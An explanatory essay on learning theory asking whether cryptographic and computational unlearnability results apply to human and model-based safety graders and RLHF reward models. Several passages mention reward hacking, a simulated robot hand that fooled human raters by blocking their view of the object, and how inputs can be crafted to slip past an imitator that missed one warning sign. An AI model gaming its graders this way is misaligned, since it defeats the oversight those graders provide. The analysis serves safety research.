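# Do worst-case unlearnability results apply to real human and model-based safety graders?

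## What does it mean to learn a safety grader?

Computational learning theory studies which rules a machine can recover from examples, and how much data and computing time this takes. Some of its best-known negative results show that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, there are rules a computer can apply quickly but no feasible procedure can recover from examples. Developers of AI systems rely heavily on models that learn from examples which answers people consider safe. Whether the negative results apply to these models depends a good deal on what "learn" and "worst case" mean.

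### Graders and imitators

A grader is a person, panel, model or program that judges what an AI system produces. Its judgment on one item is called a verdict, which may be a label such as safe or unsafe, a score, or a preference between two answers. Mathematically, the grader is a function f that takes an input x, usually a user's request together with the AI system's answer, and returns a verdict f(x).

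Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic describe a typical case in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better reply, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers trained a separate model to predict these choices, and the first batch of data contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

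A model that learns to reproduce a grader's verdicts is an imitator. An imitator of human preferences is usually called a reward model, because developers then use its scores as the reward when they train the AI system. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The grader can also be a machine. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. For helpfulness, it obtained 66,000 preference pairs by prompting one of its own language models. A language model used to make such judgments is called a judge model. In some experiments, a model called a gold grader replaces the human entirely, so that researchers can look up the true verdict on any input.

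Developers train imitators mainly because human verdicts are slow and expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that as of 2026 one human preference costs about $1 to more than $10, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the system tries, so a training run that scores a million answers would cost about $1 million to more than $10 million with people, and under $10,000 with a model.

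### Two gaps

The unlearnability theorems concern only the errors an imitator makes in reproducing its grader's judgments. Discussions of AI safety often confuse these with the grader's own errors, where its judgments differ from the truth.

The crowdworkers in the Anthropic study show the difference. Bai and colleagues told them that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A model that imitates them and rewards such links has learned its grader correctly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a starker case, in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object because people could not distinguish that from grasping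 at that angle. The survey classes such cases as problems with human feedback, and separately lists ways a reward model can fail "even from correctly-labeled training data".

A grader that misses every well-hidden harm may be very easy to learn. One that flags an answer only if it contains a word from a short list would take few examples to learn, and its imitator would miss the same harms. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, an imitator differs from its grader on 3% of answers, and the grader is wrong on 10% of the same answers. The imitator is then wrong on between 7% and 13% of them. Collecting more of the grader's verdicts can reduce the 3% but not the 10%.

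### Disagreement and the noise ceiling

The natural measure of how well an imitator g matches the grader f is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they differ. This rate is defined only relative to an input source D, the probability distribution from which the inputs come. For instance, D could be the distribution of answers that last month's version of a chatbot gave to its users. The disagreement rate is then the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) when x is drawn from D.

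Human graders complicate this because they do not always agree with themselves. Suppose a grader has a settled opinion on every answer but records the opposite verdict 10% of the time, at random. An imitator that always predicts the settled opinion will match 90% of the recorded verdicts, which is the most any imitator can achieve and is called the noise ceiling. If the grader sees the same answers again, it will repeat its earlier verdict only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The ceiling is therefore higher than the grader's agreement with itself. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives a similar result for the agreement between two human markers of the same essays.

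Real figures can be much lower. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, and made the same choice in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If every comparison is equally noisy, the arithmetic above implies a ceiling of 80%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If people were instead fully consistent on some comparisons and chose at random on the rest, the ceiling is only 68%. The true ceiling is presumably between the two, and with 75 comparisons the 68% is itself uncertain by about ten points either way.

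This changes how to interpret an imitator's score. The study's own reward model predicted only 72.8% of strong preferences, but people repeated their strong preferences only 73.9% of the time. By the same reasoning, the ceiling is between about 74% and 85%, so more than half of the model's apparent errors may be errors no imitator could avoid. *TripScore* (2025), which compares a model's judgments of travel plans with those of human annotators, makes this kind of correction explicitly. Pairs of annotators agreed on 72% of three-way verdicts, which implies a ceiling of about 84% if noise is even. That assumption also predicted quite accurately how often three annotators would all agree.

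People also disagree about safety, both with each other and with their own earlier answers. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had 40 people answer 24 safety questions about each of 990 chatbot conversations. On roughly a quarter of the conversations, the votes for safe and unsafe were nearly even. Nineteen people took part again four months later, and eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, in one case 3,199 times.

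We therefore need to specify which grader we mean. One rater, the majority of a panel of three, and the average of forty people are different functions, with different ceilings on how well a model can predict them. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which concerns how safe streets look in photographs, gives an idea of how much these ceilings can differ. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the best possible correlation between a model and the human average was 0.737. The same reliability figures imply a ceiling of about 0.37 for a single rating.

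For many preference datasets, nobody can work out the ceiling because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports this problem in the more widely used datasets. It also found one annotator who scored an identical chatbot reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

### PAC learning

The standard formal account of learning from examples, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The learner receives examples drawn at random from nature and may also question an "oracle", which Valiant says could be a human expert.

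The definition starts from a class of functions that includes the grader. The learner knows the class but not which function in it is the grader. It also does not know the input distribution, which can be any fixed distribution. We then choose a tolerated disagreement rate ε and a tolerated failure probability δ. The class is PAC learnable if a single procedure, for every function in the class and every input distribution, produces with probability at least 1 − δ an imitator that disagrees with the function at a rate of at most ε. The procedure's running time must be at most polynomial in the problem size, 1/ε and 1/δ, which rules out trying every possibility.

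Kearns, Li and colleagues, in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, work through a simple case that carries over easily to graders. Suppose a grader flags an answer only when it meets every condition on an unknown list, where each condition requires a particular feature to be present or absent. The learner starts with the strictest guess, that every possible condition is on the list. Each time it sees a flagged answer, it strikes out every condition that the answer fails to meet. It never strikes out a genuine condition, so it can err only by keeping spurious ones and missing answers it should flag. With n features, (2n/ε) × (ln 2n + ln 1/δ) flagged answers are enough. For 20 features, with ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 5,350.

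The guarantee does not cover every example. Kearns and colleagues note that there may be "very bizarre examples" of low probability, and that it would be unreasonable to expect the learner to get them right. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the examples come from a different source. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) starts from this restriction to a fixed distribution and a fixed measure of error, and proposes a wider framework in which both can vary.

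### A toy grader

Two versions of a toy grader illustrate how these ideas differ. Suppose 20 yes/no features completely describe every output of an AI system, so the grader has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs.

- The warning-sign version flags an output when at least 3 of 5 listed warning signs are present.
- The odd-count version flags an output when an odd number of 10 secret features are present (mathematicians call this a parity).

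Both are easy to compute once you know the rule, and if all inputs are equally likely, both flag exactly half of them. But they look very different to someone who has only the verdicts. In the warning-sign version, outputs with a given warning sign are flagged 69% of the time and outputs without it 31%, so a simple tally soon identifies the five features that matter. In the odd-count version, the rate is 50% for every feature, secret or not. Even someone who knows and checks nine of the ten secret features can do no better than guess.

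### Three senses of "worst case"

"Worst case" can refer to the function, the input source or a single input, and how to resolve the dispute over real graders depends on which of these applies.

A typical unlearnability theorem shows that every efficient learner fails on some member of a class of functions. The strongest theorems use pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and which no efficient test can tell from random ones. Such a theorem does not show that any particular grader is one of the hard members. No single function is unlearnable in this sense, because a program with that function already built in would "learn" it from no data. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) accordingly gives a condition on a whole class of reward functions for learnability from a finite sample. The condition concerns the amount of data, not the computing time.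 For the toy grader, the odd-count version is the worst case over functions, but its existence is no reason to think anyone uses it.

The worst case over input sources is a separate matter. Suppose nine of the ten secret features never appear in the outputs of today's AI system. On that source, the odd-count version depends on a single feature, which a learner will find almost at once. Its imitator will have a disagreement rate of zero on that source, but if a new system produces the other nine features at random, the imitator will be right only about half the time, even though the grader has not changed.

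Over single inputs, the imitator must be right every time, or at least on any input someone might try. PAC learning does not guarantee this. Suppose an imitator of the warning-sign version has missed the fifth sign and flags an output when at least 3 of the other 4 are present. If the fifth sign appears in one output in a thousand and each of the others appears in half, the imitator disagrees with the grader on about 0.04% of outputs, which few tests would detect. But anyone can get a bad output past the imitator every time by including the fifth sign and exactly two of the others.

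A grader is effectively learnable if a learner can imitate it closely enough from the verdicts available. A useful claim about a grader therefore has to specify the learner, the number of verdicts, the disagreement rate and the source of the inputs. It should also specify the selection pressure, which is how far an optimizer has pushed the inputs towards those the imitator scores highly.

### The two positions

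On one view, the theorems are correct but have little to do with real graders. People grade quickly, often with written guidelines in front of them, and respond to a modest number of recognisable features. This makes them much more like the warning-sign version of the toy grader than the odd-count version. Neural networks also have a simplicity bias. Among the many functions that fit the data, they tend to learn one that has a short description or that changes little when the input changes slightly. If human verdicts are simple in the same way, an ordinary reward model should get close to the noise ceiling with a practical number of examples, even though there are other functions it could not learn.

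The opposing view accepts that people may well be easy to imitate on ordinary outputs, but holds that those outputs are not the ones that matter. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model is typically inaccurate outside the data it has seen, and that optimization leads the AI system there. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested their own models on dialogues written by hand. The models strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of how US presidential elections work to an honest "I don't know", and the researchers concluded that the models were not robust to adversaries. On this view, a low disagreement rate on last month's outputs is weak evidence about the outputs that an optimizer or a hostile user will pick, and the theorems matter because they show that an imitator can fail on inputs that no feasible amount of sampling would have taught it to handle.

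## What do the unlearnability theorems prove?

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, the simplest negative result in learning theory, is proved by a counting argument and needs no assumptions about cryptography or computing time. The toy grader has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and any function that labels each of them safe or unsafe is a possible grader. There are therefore 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible graders, a number with 315,653 digits.

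Suppose a learner has seen the verdicts on 10,000 inputs and must predict the verdict on another input, x. If a function fits the 10,000 verdicts, reversing its verdict on x alone gives a second function that fits them equally well. The functions that fit therefore come in pairs, one flagging x and the other passing it, so any prediction is right for exactly half of them. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner scores 50% on inputs it has not seen, no matter how long it computes.

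This has little bearing on actual graders, because hardly any of those functions is one that a person or program could apply. A typical one has no description much shorter than the full list of a million verdicts. If we consider only rules with short descriptions, the picture changes completely. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the standard proof. Suppose a learner finds any rule of at most ℓ bits that fits m random verdicts from a grader that itself has such a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's disagreement rate is at most ε, provided that

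m ≥ (1/ε) × (ℓ ln 2 + ln 1/δ).

The reason is that a bad rule, one that disagrees with the grader on more than a share ε of inputs, fits a single random verdict with probability below 1 − ε and all m verdicts with probability below e^(−εm). There are at most 2^ℓ rules, so with enough verdicts it is unlikely that any bad rule fits them all.

For a rule of 10,000 bits (about 200 words of plain text), with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 139,000 verdicts. That is not far above the 106,000 labeled prompts DeepSeek used for its safety reward model. The main obstacle to learning a short rule is therefore finding it, rather than the number of verdicts, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, too many for any computer to check one by one. The more serious unlearnability theorems concern whether a faster search exists.

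### Parity with and without noise

The odd-count version of the toy grader is a parity. Tallying features fails on it, but algebra recovers its secret list. Give each feature an unknown s that equals 1 if the feature is on the list and 0 if not. If the grader flags an output that has only features 1 and 3, then s₁ + s₃ is odd. If it passes an output that has only features 1 and 4, then s₁ + s₄ is even. Adding the two sums shows that s₃ + s₄ is odd, so exactly one of features 3 and 4 is on the list. By repeating such steps, a computer can solve for all 20 unknowns in a fraction of a second. Verdicts on 30 random outputs are enough with a probability above 99.9%.

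The method works only if every verdict is correct. If the grader records the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the sum of two equations is correct with probability 82%, and the sum of 20 is correct with probability 50.6%, hardly better than a coin toss. Nobody knows an efficient method that tolerates such errors when the number of features is large. Cryptographers call the assumption that none exists "learning parities with noise" and have built encryption schemes on it. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) relies on a version in which the verdicts are close to pure noise. The paper notes that noise has little effect on the number of examples required, which still grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. The difficulty is computational, because the obvious method is to try every candidate.

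With 20 features, there are about a million possible lists, so trying them all is easy. On 200 noisy verdicts, the right list will match around 180, and almost certainly no wrong list will match more than 140. With 200 features, there are about 10⁶⁰ lists, which is too many to try.

Most human graders would count as noisy. The higher estimate of the noise ceiling for people comparing chatbot answers is 80%, which means an error rate of 20%. Solving for the list directly works only when the grader is a program, or a model set up to return the same verdict every time.

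### Learners that use only averages

Statistical-query learners, a large class that Michael Kearns defined in the 1990s, fail to learn parities even without noise. Such a learner chooses a quantity, such as the share of outputs with feature 7 that the grader flags, and receives its average over the input source to within a tolerance τ, rather than working with individual examples. A feature tally is a learner of this kind.

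Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. So for any quantity the learner asks about, at most 1/τ² parities give an average that differs by more than τ from the one random verdicts would give. If the answer matches the average for random verdicts, the learner can rule out only those parities. Suppose there are 100 features and each average is accurate to τ = 0.001, which takes about a million examples. Each question then eliminates at most a million of the roughly 10³⁰ parities, so the learner may need around 10²⁴ questions.

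This matters for reward models because developers train neural networks by gradient descent. Each step calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect its average error on a batch of examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The network therefore learns about the grader mostly through averages. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) shows that when the target is one of a large set of uncorrelated functions, such as the parities, the gradient depends very little on which function is the target, and the dependence shrinks as the set grows. Training then takes exponentially many steps, even though a suitable network can represent any parity exactly.

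Statistical-query theorems show only that each algorithm fails on some parity, which may differ between algorithms, so they don't rule out an algorithm that learns a particular parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, rule this out for one common design, a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. They prove that training such a network with a little random noise added to each step produces nothing meaningful for any fixed parity above a minimal size, including the parity of all the features. Their proof depends on a new bound on how closely a weighted vote over the features can match a large parity.

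This result is unusual because it concerns a particular function. A single function can be hard for a specified learner, although none is hard for every learner. A developer who wants to know whether an ordinary network can imitate a particular grader needs this kind of result.

The result does not extend to every use of gradient descent. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the network starts from carefully chosen weights, which do not depend on the target parity. With very small batches, the gradient still reflects individual examples, which is the information that the algebraic method uses. Nobody trains reward models from starting weights like these, so the construction is mainly a reason not to claim that neural networks cannot learn parities at all. The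 paper also summarizes evidence that assuming only well-behaved inputs, or only a well-behaved target function, does not guarantee that gradient training will work.

### Pseudorandom functions

Parities are hard for only some learners, but pseudorandom functions, if they exist, are hard for all efficient ones. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced these functions in the 1980s. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function quickly. Suppose a black box contains either the function with a randomly chosen key or a truly random function. An efficient tester without the key can submit any inputs it likes, but it can't do noticeably better than guessing which of the two is inside.

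Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali build such functions from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient test can tell from random. A grader built this way applies the generator to its key, then keeps the left half of the result if the first feature of the output being graded is absent, or the right half if it is present. It applies the generator to that half, chooses again using the second feature, and continues through all the features. The first bit of the final string is the verdict. With 128 features, this takes 128 applications of the generator, which a computer can do almost instantly.

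According to Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Valiant had already observed in his 1984 paper that such functions are unlearnable by definition. The argument is a reduction, meaning that it turns any successful learner into a tester that breaks the function's security. Goldberg and colleagues give it in full. Suppose a learner could reach 60% accuracy on a pseudorandom function with 128 features after a million examples. A tester facing the black box could then proceed as follows:

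1. Draw a million random inputs, submit them to the box, and train the learner on the verdicts.
2. Draw 1,000 new inputs at random and record the learner's predictions.
3. Submit the new inputs to the box and count how many predictions are correct.

If the box contains the pseudorandom function, about 600 predictions will be correct. If it contains a truly random function, about 500 will be correct, give or take 16, because its verdicts on new inputs are independent of everything the learner has seen. The only exception is a new input that repeats an old one, and the probability that any of the 1,000 inputs does so is below 10⁻²⁹. The tester can therefore tell the two boxes apart, which contradicts the definition, so no such learner can exist.

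The proof places no limits on how the learner works. It could be a neural network, a decision tree or a method not yet invented, because the tester uses only its predictions. The exact target of 60% doesn't matter much either. An accuracy of 51% would also break the function, although the tester would need more fresh inputs to detect it reliably.

Letting the learner choose its own examples doesn't help either. The tester can submit any input to the box, so it can pass on any query the learner makes. A developer who sends carefully selected outputs to a grader of this kind would learn no more than one who sends random outputs.

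### Small circuits and shallow networks

A grader built from a pseudorandom function is a fairly complicated program, but later results show that some much simpler programs are also hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant first showed this systematically, using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Consider the function that takes an encrypted bit and returns the original. An attacker can produce unlimited correct examples of this function by encrypting random bits. If a learner could work out the decryption function from these examples, it would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, any class of functions that includes the decryption function is hard to learn.

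Kearns and Valiant showed that surprisingly small circuits can compute the decryption function for encryption schemes based on problems such as factoring large numbers. If the input includes some intermediate steps of the calculation, a Boolean formula of modest size can do the rest. A Boolean formula is a combination of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, so it looks much more like something a set of written guidelines might contain.

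Kearns and Valiant also insisted that a hardness result should hold whatever form the imitator takes. Many older results hold only for imitators of a particular form. For example, the warning-sign version of the toy grader uses a 3-of-5 rule, which is a vote in which each feature has a weight of 0 or 1. Blanc and colleagues cite a proof by Pitt and Valiant that rules of this type are not efficiently learnable in general if the imitator must have the same form, unless every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has an efficient randomized algorithm. But if the imitator can use fractional weights, linear programming, a standard optimization method, can efficiently find weights that fit all the verdicts. There are fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ different weighted votes over 20 features, so by the formula above, about 5,600 verdicts from any input source are enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence.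 Reward models can have any weights that training produces, so only results that hold for every form of imitator apply to them.

A single artificial neuron computes roughly a weighted vote, and adding one more layer is enough to make learning hard. *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (Karchmer, 2023) describes a theorem by Klivans and Sherstov about circuits that take a majority vote over the results of many weighted votes. These circuits are essentially neural networks with one hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can learn them from examples for every possible source of inputs, assuming that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids are hard. Many newer encryption schemes rely on the same family of problems.

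Karchmer also proves a result in the other direction, which gives some idea of what makes graders easy to learn. Suppose two people must together predict a grader's verdict on an output. One has a complete description of the grader but can't see the output, and the other sees the output but knows nothing about the grader. Suppose also that, for every grader in a given family, they can always beat chance by exchanging c bits, whatever the input source. If an efficient process generates the graders, an algorithm can then learn most of them in time polynomial in 2^c and the other relevant quantities.

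The warning-sign graders meet this condition. The first person picks one of the five listed signs at random and names it, which takes 5 bits if there are 20 features. The second replies with 1 bit saying whether the sign is present, and they flag the output if it is. This procedure is right at least 60% of the time on every possible output, because outputs that should be flagged have at least 3 of the 5 signs and all others have at most 2. No short conversation works for parities, because the number of bits the two people must exchange grows in proportion to the number of features.

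### Hard on ordinary inputs

In the unlearnability theorems for pseudorandom functions, "worst case" refers only to the choice of function. The key and the inputs in the reduction are all random, and an efficient process can generate them. For almost every key, the imitator fails on typical inputs, not just on rare or contrived ones.

The hard functions are less exceptional than even this suggests. Karchmer points out that proofs in the style of Kearns and Valiant give an efficient procedure for generating hard functions at random. For the shallow networks that Klivans and Sherstov studied, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance on the functions this procedure generates.

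A developer would notice this kind of hardness immediately, because an imitator of a pseudorandom grader would get about 50% of fresh verdicts right, however much data it had. If imitators of the Anthropic and DeepSeek graders described earlier predict fresh verdicts much better than chance, those graders cannot be pseudorandom on their usual inputs. Similarly, if a reward model gets 70% of fresh comparisons right, that is evidence against pseudorandomness as the explanation for the remaining 30%, though it does not rule out something similar on a small part of the input source.

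A grader could, for example, apply a simple rule to 99% of outputs and a pseudorandom function to the other 1%. An imitator that learned the simple rule perfectly would still do no better than random guessing on that 1%. It would disagree with the grader on about 0.5% of all outputs, and no feasible amount of training would reduce that rate. The theorems allow for such graders, but they do not show that any real grader works this way, or that an adversary could find the outputs on which its imitator fails.

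### What the theorems leave open

To apply a hardness theorem to a particular grader, one would have to show that the grader belongs to a hard class and that the learner has no useful prior information about it. The proofs meet the second condition by choosing the key at random and giving the learner no knowledge of it. But developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including people's opinions about what is harmful. If human standards were the key, the learner would have seen much of it before reward-model training began.

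The theorems are also asymptotic, meaning they describe how computing time grows with the size of the problem but give no figure for any particular size. Researchers believe noisy parity is a hard class of problems, yet a laptop can find the secret list in seconds when there are only 20 features. Breaking a modern cipher with a 128-bit key is almost certainly infeasible, but no theorem establishes this, and confidence in it comes from decades of failed attacks.

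All of the results about efficient learners in general rest on unproven assumptions. Pseudorandom functions exist only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, but a proof would also settle the P versus NP question by showing that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no efficient algorithm. There is no way to avoid this difficulty entirely. Blanc and colleagues cite an observation by Pitt and Valiant that if every problem with quickly checkable solutions had an efficient algorithm, almost every class of functions that researchers commonly study would be efficiently learnable from a modest number of examples.

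Deriving unlearnability from P ≠ NP alone would be reassuring, because that assumption is weaker than those of cryptography. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found that the usual proof techniques can't do this without consequences that most theorists consider very unlikely. Blanc and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the learner's number of examples as well as its computing time. In their construction, each function corresponds to a logic puzzle. Each of a few informative inputs identifies the puzzle and reveals one bit of an encoded version of its solution. A learner with unlimited computing time needs only one informative example, because it can solve the puzzle and work out the remaining bits. An efficient learner needs enough examples to see most of the bits.

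Under a stronger but still standard assumption, the number of examples can determine whether learning takes linear or exponential time. If the puzzle has n variables, a number of examples proportional to n is enough to learn the function in time proportional to n, but a learner with only a small fixed fraction of that number needs exponential time. Human verdicts cost a dollar or more each, so some graders might be hard to imitate only because the developer has bought too few verdicts. Buying more would then solve the problem, which it would not do for a pseudorandom function.

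Success in practice doesn't contradict the theorems. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the theorems are about learning arbitrary circuits, and that nobody has shown that deployed learning algorithms can do that or break standard cryptography. Researchers believe that learning neural networks is intractable in general, yet supervised learning is often easy in practice. It remains hard to say exactly which features of natural data make it easy, though the simplicity bias of neural networks may be part of the explanation. Golowich and colleagues treat this gap between theory and practice as a reason to look for different theorems. They conclude that it's more useful to ask whether one learning task is harder than another than to show that both are hard in the worst case.

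### Uses in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, have begun to cite such results. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue from cryptographic assumptions that filters outside a language model cannot guarantee safety in general.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies a different problem, in which N agents, some human and some artificial, must reach approximate agreement on M objectives. Each agent starts with its own beliefs, and the agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective are within ε of each other. Nayebi proves that in some cases they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε), even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited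 computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

Nayebi calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle because encoding a very large set of human values would take an impractical amount of communication. The name makes it easy to confuse Nayebi's bound on how much agents must communicate with the counting theorem, which is about predicting verdicts on unseen inputs. A single grader with fixed guidelines could be trivial to imitate even if a thousand people could never agree on what the guidelines should be.

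Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about a very rare situation, they may need an enormous number of samples before either notices. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in its reward, is "globally inevitable" when the number of possible situations is large. This goes further than the proof, which shows that, for a certain family of sampling procedures, there are tasks and pairs of agents for which a rare disagreement takes a very large number of samples to find. It doesn't show that a given reward model has flaws of this kind or that an optimizer would find them.

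For just two agents, one task and very lenient standards, Nayebi estimates that around 10 to the power of 19 trillion steps would be needed. This figure should be read with care because it is an upper limit for one particular procedure, and another might be much faster. Nayebi's practical advice, which does not depend on the figure, is to agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, because uniform sampling will tend to miss those situations.

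## Do real graders compute anything like the hard functions?

Whether a real grader could belong to one of the hard classes depends on what it computes, which is very different for a crowdworker than for a program that runs hidden tests.

### Four kinds of grader

A person grading under a time limit reads an answer once or twice, compares it with the guidelines or a general sense of what is harmful, and gives a verdict within a few minutes. That is too little time for long exact calculations. The pseudorandom grader with 128 features applies its generator 128 times. Even at an optimistic thousand elementary steps per application, a person doing one step per second would need about 36 hours per verdict. But reading involves little conscious arithmetic and a great deal of fast parallel processing that nobody can write down as a rule, so the slowness of mental arithmetic doesn't prove that human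 verdicts are simple.

A one-pass judge model reads the output and immediately gives a verdict. Most judge models are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers regardless of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarize earlier proofs that a one-pass transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, each of which takes a weighted vote, like the warning-sign version of the toy grader. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the number of layers is fixed.

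This rules out some tasks that sound easy. Suppose an AI agent's log records thousands of swaps between five files, and the grader must say which file ended up with the confidential contents. A person with a pencil could do this by going through the log line by line. Under a standard conjecture, no one-pass transformer can do it for logs of every length, because longer logs require more updates in sequence while the transformer's number of layers stays fixed.

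Some judge models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and they can use that text as a memory. Merrill and Sabharwal show that how much this helps depends on how much the model writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow the file swaps, along with any other process that has a fixed number of possible states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the model simulates one step of a simple computer with each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The proof assumes small changes to the standard transformer design. A judge that reasons at length could therefore, in principle, compute a pseudorandom function if it had the right weights, but the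 result doesn't show whether training would produce them.

The remaining kind of grader runs code, checks hidden tests or looks up private information. It can compute anything a program can compute in the time available, including a modern cipher, which takes a fraction of a second. Its verdict can also depend on information that isn't in the AI system's output.

### Secret keys and exact mixing

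The usual argument that real graders are not hard in the theorems' sense starts from two properties the hard functions need. They depend on a random secret, such as a key or a list of features, about which the learner has no other information. They also combine their inputs exactly, so a small change anywhere can reverse the verdict.

The toy grader illustrates how unusual this mixing is. Adding or removing one randomly chosen feature reverses the odd-count verdict 50% of the time, because that verdict depends on 10 of the 20 features. A pseudorandom verdict also reverses about 50% of the time. The warning-sign verdict reverses only 9.4% of the time, because the chosen feature must be one of the five signs and exactly two of the other four must be present.

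The ways human standards develop don't seem to produce a random key or exact mixing. People learn what counts as harmful from other people's examples and explanations, and a standard that couldn't be learned this way probably wouldn't last. Companies write guidelines for many workers to apply consistently. Judge models learn from people's writing and often from their labels. A careless grader would also struggle with exact mixing. Someone with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of the 128 steps would complete them all correctly only 28% of the time, and their other verdicts would be little better than chance.

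The argument does fail for some programs. Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, mention message authentication as one of the main uses of pseudorandom functions. Suppose a company allows an AI agent to make a payment only if the request carries a code computed from the request and a secret key. A grader that checks these codes has a real key and real mixing. If half the requests carry valid codes and half carry random ones, an imitator will do no better than chance on new requests, no matter how many verdicts it has seen. A developer has no reason to train an imitator of this check alone, since running the check takes very little computation. But the check could be one part of a larger grader that a developer does want to imitate.

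A similar debate took place some years ago in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI* (FAI stands for "friendly AI"). The conjecture concerns networks whose points must be colored to satisfy many constraints. It implies that, unless P = NP, there is some number of colors for which no efficient method can distinguish networks where at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from those where at most 1% can. The opening post argued that maximizing human happiness is essentially the same problem, so we should worry that even approximate solutions are out of reach.

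One commenter replied that the conjecture is about the worst case, and nobody is choosing human values adversarially to make the problem hard. Another compared the problem to computer programs, where no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, yet it is easy to write one that provably does. A third argued that real physical problems have structure the abstract versions lack, since things mostly interact with what is near them.

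Other participants were not convinced, because difficult instances of these problems occur in the design of chips, circuit boards and compilers without anyone putting them there on purpose. Participants also disagreed about whether typical instances are about as hard as the worst ones.

The thread is about finding the best outcome rather than learning a rule from examples, but the reply applies equally well to graders. It removes the reason to assume a real grader is as hard to learn as the worst function in its class, but it doesn't show the grader is easy to learn. Showing that would require identifying the structure that makes it easy and checking that a learner can use it.

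### Shallow circuits can still be hard to learn

A fixed number of layers doesn't by itself rule out that a one-pass judge computes something like the hard functions, because Naor and Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC⁰, the class of functions computable by constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits.

In this construction, the key is a list of numbers, one for each feature plus one extra. To grade an output, we multiply the extra number by the numbers for the features present. We then raise a fixed public number to the power of the result, divide by a large prime, and keep the remainder. For a small example, let the prime be 23, the public number 2, and the extra number 3, and let features 1, 2 and 3 have the numbers 5, 7 and 2.

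- If features 1 and 3 are present, the power is 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, and 2³⁰ leaves a remainder of 3.
- If feature 2 is present as well, the power is 210, and 2²¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 2.

When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell these remainders from random ones without the key. A further step can reduce each remainder to a single bit, which serves as the verdict. The security proof relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard cryptographic assumption about powers of numbers. Naor and Reingold also give a similar construction that is secure if factoring large numbers is hard.

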